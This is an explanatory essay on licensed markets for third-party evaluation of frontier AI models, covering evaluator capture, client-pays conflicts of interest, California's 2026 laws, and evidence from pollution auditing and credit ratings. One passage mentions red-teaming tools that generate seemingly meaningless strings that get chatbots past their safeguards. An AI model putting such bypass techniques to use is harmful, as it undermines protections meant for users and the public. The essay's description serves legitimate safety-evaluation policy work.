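# How licensed markets for AI evaluation can fail: capture, lenient competition, weak licences and poor oversight

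## How a licensed market for AI evaluation is meant to work

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or an audit of the safety measures around it. Evaluations matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, because some of the harms they might cause (help with a biological weapon, an attack on computer networks, loss of human control) would fall on people who never bought or used them. A regulatory market is one proposal for having someone other than a model's developer evaluate it. The government licenses several competing private organisations to do evaluations, and AI developers either must buy an assessment from one of them or gain a legal advantage if they do.

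Three parties take part. The developer is the company that builds the model. The evaluator is a private organisation, for-profit or nonprofit, that tests the model or audits the developer's safety measures. An evaluator that government has approved for the task is a licensed evaluator, which US bills and laws call an independent verification organisation (IVO). Government sets the goal, grants the licences and supervises the evaluators, but does not normally test the models itself.

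*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), an article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, gives the fullest account of the design. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on legal and regulatory design for AI. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and which the scheme would regulate. They call the evaluator a "private regulator". With authority from its contract and from government, it could write requirements for a developer, monitor compliance and collect fines. Under the laws that California passed in 2026, evaluators only assess and report.

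### One evaluation, step by step

Hadfield and Clark work through the case of a frontier model that someone might misuse to make a biological weapon.

The government first sets an outcome standard, a rule that specifies the result and leaves the method open. In some fields the result is a number. A government could cap the accident rate of self-driving cars and let evaluators find their own ways of keeping cars under the cap. Bioweapon risk has no comparable number yet, so Hadfield and Clark start from a principle. An evaluator's work must justify high confidence that a model will withstand the strongest known attacks aimed at helping non-state groups produce the toxins that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention classes as bioterror agents. An expert group within the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence, which known attacks are the strongest and how much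 resistance is enough, and would update those decisions as knowledge improved.

The licence standard follows from the outcome standard and sets out what an evaluator must show to obtain and keep its licence. Government announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one of these companies, whether the developer releases its models openly or keeps them closed. Applicants submit their methods, and the expert group offers early guidance and decides on the first applications. With experience, the standard develops into either more detailed qualitative requirements or metrics.

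The developer chooses among the evaluators on the market by comparing their prices and the burden each would put on its business. It then signs a contract with one and pays the fee, and it can switch to another later. This is called the client-pays model, and it creates a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays the firm that evaluates it.

The evaluator then picks testers and tests, and may build its own tools. Hadfield and Clark mention one kind of tool that already exists, models that generate strings of seemingly meaningless characters that get a public chatbot past its safeguards when a user adds them to a request. In 2023, outside any licensing scheme, Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study and red-team how its systems might speed up efforts to build biological weapons. Testing under a licence might look much the same, but the company and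 its contractor would no longer decide between themselves whether it was good enough.

The evaluator reports what it found and, in Hadfield and Clark's version, can require the developer to fix it. A false approval is a favourable verdict on a model or developer that does not meet the standard. The licensed market exists to keep false approvals rare.

Government's remaining task is to check the evaluators. It examines an applicant's system before granting a licence and keeps auditing afterwards. It can add conditions to a failing evaluator's licence, or suspend or revoke it. How government would check depends on the field. For self-driving cars, it could compare crash rates among different evaluators' clients. For banks, it could sample transactions at random and look for money laundering that an evaluator had missed. Counting failures wouldn't work for bioweapon risk, because the scheme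 exists to prevent even one successful attack, and government could learn very little about any one evaluator from a year without attacks. So the expert group would have to judge the evaluators' systems, technology and performance directly, perhaps quite often at first. One way to do that is a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of an evaluation to check its accuracy.

### Price competition under a fixed standard

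Hadfield and Clark's central claim about their design is that evaluators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, by which they mean how well an evaluator achieves the public goal.

In an ordinary market, a buyer who gets a bad product suffers for it and switches to another seller. But a developer that buys a weak evaluation may not suffer, and it gets approval sooner and with fewer changes to its model. Without licences, competition would therefore reward the most lenient evaluator. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that its approach achieves the outcome government requires, and it will lose the licence if it stops doing so. Licensed evaluators can then win customers only by achieving that outcome more cheaply or with less disruption, so competition encourages better testing technology instead of leniency.

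A licence takes quality out of competition only to the extent that its standard covers what matters and government can tell when an evaluator falls below it. Hadfield and Clark treat this as a condition that government has to bring about. They warn of evaluators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", which could not happen if a licence fixed quality by itself. If an evaluator gives its testers two weeks when four would have found the flaw, and nobody outside can see the difference, competition can again push quality down.

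Hadfield and Clark think that good design could make this kind of supervision easier than direct regulation. Government might supervise five or ten evaluators instead of 1,000 companies. It would get data from several sources, and rival evaluators would have a motive to expose one another's cheating. Having fewer organisations to supervise would help more in a field with many companies, such as hiring software, than in frontier AI, which has so few developers that there could be almost as many evaluators.

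### Why not government alone, or industry alone

Hadfield and Clark accept these demands on government because they think the simpler arrangements are worse. They say that government on its own has a technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and that this gets harder as the systems grow more complex. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks. But as Hadfield and Clark read them, neither specifies what level of risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

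Governments have mostly looked to industry standards bodies for the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark see a democratic deficit in this, because private actors whom voters cannot remove make political choices. The technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization consist mainly of engineers, most of whom work for companies that will adopt the standards. Its 2023 standard for managing AI requires a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but the business still decides what fairness requires. Private standards worked well enough for steam boilers, for which the Franklin Institute wrote safety rules in 1836, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats. People disagree about how much risk of misuse to accept in exchange for a more useful model, and engineers at the affected companies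 have no mandate to settle the question. Developers' own red-teaming may be skilled and well funded, but it has the same weakness, because managers and boards decide what result is good enough.

In a regulatory market, public bodies choose the outcome and evaluators supply the technique. Because evaluators sell a service, private investors also have a reason to fund its development, and much of Hadfield and Clark's argument rests on this incentive. They cite a 2024 estimate that only two per cent of AI research concerns safety, and they doubt that publicly employed engineers would have the incentives or support to invent new testing technology.

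Hadfield and Clark's own survey of the field contains some evidence that public bodies can do part of this work. China's national standards body has set numerical thresholds for the country's generative AI rules. On test banks of at least 500 questions each, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The United Kingdom has a state institute whose mission is to provide publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems. However, Hadfield and Clark observe that nobody yet knows how the Chinese thresholds affect the quality and cost of the systems. They also concede that their own scheme would not remove the government's need for technical expertise. It would still need in-house experts to judge the licensed evaluators.

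Hadfield and Clark also argue that regulatory markets could work internationally without common rules. Developers sell across borders, but countries rarely agree on how to regulate them; an effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. In a regulatory market, each country would set its own outcome standard and decide which evaluators to license. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven evaluators of facial recognition software. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the software's output, and one convenes human panels similar to juries. One country licenses all seven. Another distrusts the panels and licenses six, and a third distrusts audits of training data and licenses four. A developer chooses an evaluator based on the markets it wants to enter, and no government has to give up its own goals. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge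 that this arrangement also gives a developer a reason to lobby any country that has refused to license its preferred evaluator.

### From preprint to statute

Hadfield introduced the general model in a 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, and Clark and Hadfield (2020) applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They released the first version of that preprint in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI, where Clark then worked, released its language model GPT-2. The preprint already includes the three parties and the duty to buy. It also distinguishes a regulatory market, in which government determines the outcome, from self-regulation, in which the regulated firm does. The worked example concerns commercial drones and the risk of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI model err.

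In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield also examined four existing systems that mix public and private regulation. They drew warnings from the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and more hopeful lessons from the private certification of medical devices and the United Kingdom's approved regulators of legal services.

The later *Jurimetrics* article changed the example to the red-teaming of frontier models and gave both the democratic and the technical deficit as reasons for the design. It kept Boeing and the rating agencies as cautionary tales. By then, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had also come to support the idea. He had long advocated leaving AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

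Clark and Hadfield suggested in the preprint that the system might begin with voluntary industry efforts, as a precursor to government oversight. California has begun in roughly that way, except that the state is already writing the rules for evaluators.

### The laws and bills of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates the status of IVO, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Nine days after signing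 the law, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought that deadline forward to 1 May 2027, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. According to the same briefing, the register must be operating by the following December, and from 1 January 2029 no unregistered person may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law.

California's SB 813 provides for the evaluators in Hadfield and Clark's model but lacks most of the model's other parts. It has no outcome standard, since it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Under the statute, no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in the state, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers who are audited gain a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that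 an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording refers to the performance of the audit and doesn't mention its result.

SB 813 changed several times, so any comment on it needs a date. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would originally have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models. A developer facing a claim for injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time, though the claimant could rebut that presumption. This kind of provision is called a safe harbour, meaning full or partial legal protection that a developer gains by passing an evaluation.

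The January 2026 version had no such presumption. Under that version, a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would choose the IVOs, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). The same analysis names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, as the bill's source. An analysis from the California Assembly describes a later text in which auditors could also assess models against an "advanced safety standard". On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards and stated explicitly that audits were voluntary. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those amendments in a letter the next day but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. The Senate accepted the amended bill on 30 August by 37 votes to 0. Criticism of the certificates and their safe harbour therefore concerns the original bill, and criticism of the commission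 or its standards concerns the texts of January to August 2026. Only objections to the voluntary scheme, such as BSA's, apply to the law Newsom signed.

California may yet create a nearly complete regulatory market. Newsom's order also set up a panel of four outside experts, including Hadfield, and on 18 November Newsom released recommendations on which the panel had advised. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an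 AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, and that the panel wants California to consider assigning evaluators to developers itself, which would depart from the client-pays model.

None of it binds anyone without legislation. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action, but the commitment CalMatters quotes covers incident reporting and shutdown powers and does not mention licensing evaluators.

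Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill would place duties on frontier developers, tiered by size, including independent audits, incident reporting and risk-management frameworks, according to the sponsors' summary as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards for those audits, to avoid differing state rules. The bill has sponsors from both parties, which may help it pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses, and the Democrats take control of the House, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data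 Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes. Connecticut has taken the smaller step of a pilot for up to five IVOs.

| Scheme | Who must buy an evaluation | Government's part | What an evaluation brings the developer | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | Every developer in the regulated field | Sets outcomes; licenses and audits evaluators; can revoke licences | Fulfils a legal duty | Academic proposal |
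| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | No one | Designates IVOs and registers auditors | The audit is relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit | Signed 9 September 2026; IVO criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California: November recommendations | AI companies under the new state standards | Sets baseline standards; licenses IVOs; may assign them | Evidence of compliance with mandatory standards | Needs legislation |
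| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Sets national standards for audits | Fulfils a federal duty | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

Any step from outcome standard to revoked licence can fail. An evaluator paid by developers may hesitate to fail them. It may also depend on them for access to their models, for information and for its staff's next jobs, which can lead to evaluator capture, in which it serves the developers' interests instead of the public's. Developers can go evaluator shopping, or search for the evaluator most likely to approve them. If evaluators loosen their standards one after another to win or keep business, or if the governments that license them do so, the result is a race to the bottom. A licence standard that tests too little lets weak evaluators in alongside good ones. Where evaluators are scarce, government may not dare to revoke a licence,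 because developers would have nowhere else to go, and an evaluator that faces no penalty for a false approval has little reason to avoid one. Government supervision is supposed to catch all of these failures, but a government may lack the staff, the money or the will to supervise, and Hadfield and Clark say plainly that their model cannot supply the will.

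## When developers choose and pay their evaluators

Under most schemes now in law or before legislators, the developer chooses which evaluator to pay. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as a key design flaw in the FRONTIER Act, in Connecticut's pilot and in the version of SB 813 that offered developers a shield from liability. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake. An evaluator that takes only its agreed fee still has a financial reason to approve, even though none of these schemes allows a developer to buy a verdict and selling one would be fraud.

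### What a refusal costs

An evaluator that believes a model falls short of the standard risks losing future fees if it refuses approval, because the developer may hire someone else next time. If it approves the model, it keeps the client and suffers only if somebody discovers that the approval was false and acts on the discovery. Wrongful refusals come to light much faster, because the developer will complain at once. A false approval may go unnoticed for years, or for ever if nobody attempts the misuse that the evaluator should have caught.

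A developer can influence its evaluators without threatening them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is second-hand, she doesn't name the evaluators, and their worry is about access to the models as well as contracts. Still, it shows that wanting to be let back in can be enough to make evaluators careful. An evaluator can soften a sentence, leave out a doubtful result or stop testing a week early, and each of these choices is easy to defend on its own.

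Some invented figures show the size of the incentive. Say that the evaluator's relationship with the developer is worth $10 million in future fees, and that a refusal raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, from 20 to 70 per cent. Refusing then costs the evaluator $5 million in expectation. Say also that a false approval costs it $20 million in fines and lost business if someone discovers and punishes it. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the false approval costs $2 million in expectation, and the evaluator comes out $3 million ahead by approving. The two costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 25 per cent. In general:

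break-even chance of discovery = (rise in the chance of losing the client × value of the client) ÷ loss on discovery

A false approval is profitable below the break-even chance. The value of the client includes anything else the evaluator sells to it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. An evaluator that has already decided to approve can also save money on testing. If it saves $1 million, the gain from approving rises to $6 million and the break-even chance rises to 30 per cent.

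The risk to its reputation discourages an evaluator from this, provided that its customers want accurate verdicts. If a scandal would also drive away $20 million of business from other customers, the loss on discovery doubles and the break-even chance of discovery falls to 12.5 per cent. But many of those other customers are developers, and some may prefer an evaluator known to be lenient.

Professional ethics can lower the break-even chance of discovery further, because a conscientious evaluator dislikes signing a false approval even if nobody will ever find out. If it would give up $3 million to avoid signing one, its net gain from approving is only $2 million, and a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If it would give up more than $5 million, it refuses whatever the chance. But ethics helps only when the evaluator recognises that the approval is false, and an evaluator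 who wants to keep a client may sincerely read an ambiguous result in the client's favour.

| Invented case | Net gain from a false approval, before discovery | Loss on discovery | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Skipping tests also saves $1 million | $6 million | $20 million | 30% |
| Discovery also drives away $20 million of other business | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |
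| Evaluator would give up $3 million to avoid signing | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |

To find out how often real evaluators give in, someone has to change how they are paid and see what happens to their verdicts, because arithmetic of this kind can't measure it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that did this with environmental auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

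Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants that paid for an audit reported an average price of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

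The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, without telling their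 auditors in advance.

The ordinary system was badly corrupted. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-checks. Auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

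The reforms reduced false readings of this kind by about 80 per cent. Some remained, since 39 per cent of particle readings at the reformed plants still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. New incentives changed these firms' reports, whatever attachments they had to their clients. This bears on a pessimistic claim by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

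Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly above the limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

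The researchers changed everything at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from taking the choice and the payment away from the plants. There is some weaker evidence about the other parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors who had recently undergone a back-check also reported more accurately at ordinary plants. Duflo and colleagues think that each part would have done much less alone. With higher pay and no checks, an auditor could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If auditors were assigned to plants but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

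For the invented evaluator, the chance of discovery needed to deter dishonesty also depends on whether the developer can take its business elsewhere after a refusal. When the developer can, the chance must be 25 per cent for honesty to be the more profitable choice, so a 20 per cent chance would not deter the evaluator. A 20 per cent chance would be more than enough if the developer could no longer switch.

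How far this carries over to AI depends largely on whether anyone can check an evaluator's work as reliably. Legal pollution limits are numerical, and a second team can repeat a reading a few days later with the same technology. An AI evaluator's score on a fixed set of questions is about as easy to repeat. But much of the testing for bioweapon risk depends on how hard and how cleverly testers try to get past a model's safeguards, so two honest teams may reach different results. Paying evaluators to match a back-check might then push them towards the most predictable tests.

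Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants to assign among them. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in a more concentrated market, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more. They add that in recent American history, very concentrated markets have produced unreliable reports when regulators didn't oversee them.

### Who pays for a bond rating

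A bond rating is more like an AI evaluation than a pollution reading is, because it is an expert opinion about how likely a borrower is to default, and most borrowers never do. The rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers, the organisations whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

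Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once both charged issuers, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improvement in the economy or in the bonds themselves should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why the difference disappeared.

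In a summary of their work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if S&P had raised one bond in five by a whole category and left the rest unchanged. They estimate that this lowered issuers' borrowing costs by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern found by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies in a more recent period, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

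The S&P study comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of who pays, since no one began assigning agencies to issuers or checking their ratings at the same time. But S&P was a single agency that chose when to start charging issuers, and it could have changed its rating methods around then. A comparison with Moody's can't rule this out, though a general change of method would not obviously have favoured only the bonds where S&P's conflict of interest was largest.

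A more serious difficulty is that the higher ratings may have been right. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties*, published in 2014, explains the increase differently. It argues that a contract between an agency and an issuer should improve the flow of non-public information. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher issuer profits later. An AI developer might likewise show more to an evaluator it had hired and trusted. The evaluator could then be better informed but still reluctant to refuse approval, so evidence that payment makes verdicts more favourable doesn't show whether it makes them worse.

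The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and argues that payment by issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings. This is evidence that the ratings put securities in the right order, but ratings can do that and still all be too high. That problem matters more for an AI evaluator, because a model passes by meeting a standard, not by beating another model.

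Changing who pays the evaluator can also replace one conflict of interest with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli's explanation is that some investors want those yields but face capital requirements that depend on ratings, so they benefit from generous ratings too. Attaching legal consequences to a rating can therefore create pressure for leniency, whoever pays. An AI evaluation that brings a safe harbour might create similar pressure, and so might one paid for by a government keen to see its country's models on sale.

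### Assigning evaluators and pooling the money

Rules on conflicts of interest are the mildest remedy. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), says it is relatively uncontroversial that auditors' independence should be measured against a professional standard, and notes that independence depends partly on what other services an auditor has sold to the same client. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and limit their conflicts. Such measures can deal with shareholdings and with the kind of consulting Arthur Andersen sold to its audit clients, but the evaluator still wants the developer to renew its contract.

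Assignment removes much of that hope. If a third party chooses each developer's evaluator, and the evaluator sells the developer nothing else, a refusal no longer puts the evaluator's future fees at risk. In the invented example, the $5 million cost of refusing falls to zero. The third party can assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, or choose the one it thinks best for the case. Random assignment is harder for either side to influence, but it ignores expertise.

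Anthropic (2026) suggests a limited form of assignment in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. Agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases". By default, though, each large developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator itself. California's expert panel also wants the state to consider assigning evaluators.

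Under pooled funding, evaluators aren't paid directly by the developers they evaluate. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a shared pot. She fears that AI auditing will repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, where sellers could shop around for a rating before the 2008 crash. The station's report says that Anthropic has endorsed the idea, and Anthropic's own text supports this, with some qualifications. It recommends that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends financially on any given developer. It later lists a common industry fund among the safeguards that licensing rules "could include". These recommendations for governments to consider don't commit Anthropic to paying into a fund before one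 exists.

Paying evaluators from a pool does little if the developer still chooses them, because an evaluator that refuses approval can still lose the next job. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where a fixed fee from a central pool would by itself have left plants free to look for favourable auditors. Anthropic's default arrangement has this gap unless a government adds random assignment, which Anthropic mentions as an option.

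In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund that would choose evaluators as well as pay them. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, which would mean contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society, and set the criteria for evaluators. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

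The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. This is convenient, but an evaluator that once depended on one developer may come to depend on the whole industry, and it could lose all its work at once if developers collectively think it too strict. Koivula and Tlaie propose independent management partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money, and it might also give evaluators some protection from this pressure. A levy fixed by statute would help more than voluntary contributions, which a developer can threaten to stop paying.

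### Fixed fees and fixed terms

A fixed fee stops the developer from paying more for a pass or pushing the price too low for proper testing. A more modest measure is to require payment in advance. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for their ratings. This protects the fee for the current job but not the next contract, which was all the evaluator stood to lose in the invented example.

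Setting the fee would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the researchers could apply the regulator's sampling charges to an average plant. A new model may have unfamiliar capabilities that take weeks of extra work to test, and under a flat fee the evaluator would bear the cost of that work. A scale based on the kind of tests required would reduce this problem, but someone would have to revise it often, and evaluators and developers would both lobby over it.

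If a developer has to keep its evaluator for a fixed term of, say, three years, it can't replace the evaluator after one unwelcome report. If the contract is also non-renewable, the evaluator has nothing more to gain from pleasing that client near the end of the term. Mählmann (2011) gives a reason to limit long relationships in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* Firms that had stayed longer with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but they didn't default less often. The advantage was larger among firms with more incentive to manipulate the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, since they demanded a discount on those firms' bonds.

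Koivula and Tlaie therefore want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Rotation on its own looks weak, however. Gujarat's ordinary system already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particle standard. The limit did not restrict dismissal within the three years, and an auditor that had to leave one plant could take its reputation for leniency to the next. Rotation is also inefficient when a new evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments for such work, which let an evaluator build up knowledge but also give it more time to grow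 close to the client.

### Whether a market can work without choice

The main objection to assigning evaluators to developers is that it removes the choice a market depends on. Hadfield and Clark count on competition for clients to reward better testing tools. If a lottery assigns the work at a fixed price, an evaluator that learns to test in half the time wins no extra clients, and a developer that draws a slow or careless evaluator can't switch to another.

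This objection is strong against a pure lottery, but assigned evaluators can still compete in other ways. An evaluator on a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves, so it still has a reason to work more efficiently, and also to skimp if nobody checks its work. The assigning body can also give more work to evaluators with better records, much as the Gujarat trial paid more to accurate auditors. Evaluators would then compete to impress that body instead of the developer. Anthropic's rating scheme is a step in this direction. This approach works only if government can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that writes well, a skill that Hadfield and Clark's model already requires. In Gujarat, more auditors applied to join the reformed system than it could use, although above-market pay must have helped.

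As a compromise, developers could choose their main evaluator while government assigns a second one to repeat part of the work. AI researchers and evaluators made a related request in their letter, that developers give several evaluation groups access to their models. In the invented example, if the second evaluator had an even chance of exposing a false approval, the first evaluator's expected cost of giving one would rise to $10 million, twice what it loses by refusing. Developers would keep their choice and the price competition that goes with it, but somebody would have to pay for two evaluations and find enough evaluators to do them.

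There is little evidence on how assigning evaluators to developers affects innovation. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Their trial lasted two years and used standard ways of measuring pollution, so it tested whether auditors would report honestly with existing methods. Hadfield and Clark most want a market in AI evaluation to produce better methods, but the trial gave auditors no occasion to invent them.

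## Capture through access, information and careers

An evaluator can depend on a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure the use of their models. METR couldn't study an unreleased model unless the developer agreed.

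Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan described evaluators as careful because they want developers to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's report, she asks what they are avoiding saying to keep their access and contracts, but she gives no example of a finding that anyone has dropped. Her account is evidence that evaluators depend on developers, but it does not show that an evaluator changed a verdict. An earlier, harsher draft would show that, as would a stricter verdict on the same model from an evaluator that does not depend on the developer for access or contracts.

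### Access to models, records and staff

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about a standards body founded by former OpenAI employees, reports that independent auditors typically have access only to public APIs, the same connections that customers' software uses to reach a model. They rarely get to examine training data, code or documentation.

Limited access favours the developer even if nobody is hiding anything, because an evaluator can report only the faults it sees. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, misbehaves in one run in 500. An evaluator that receives 200 runs chosen at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.998 to the power of 200). With 2,000 runs, that chance falls to 2 per cent. The evaluator can't calculate these chances if the developer picks the runs.

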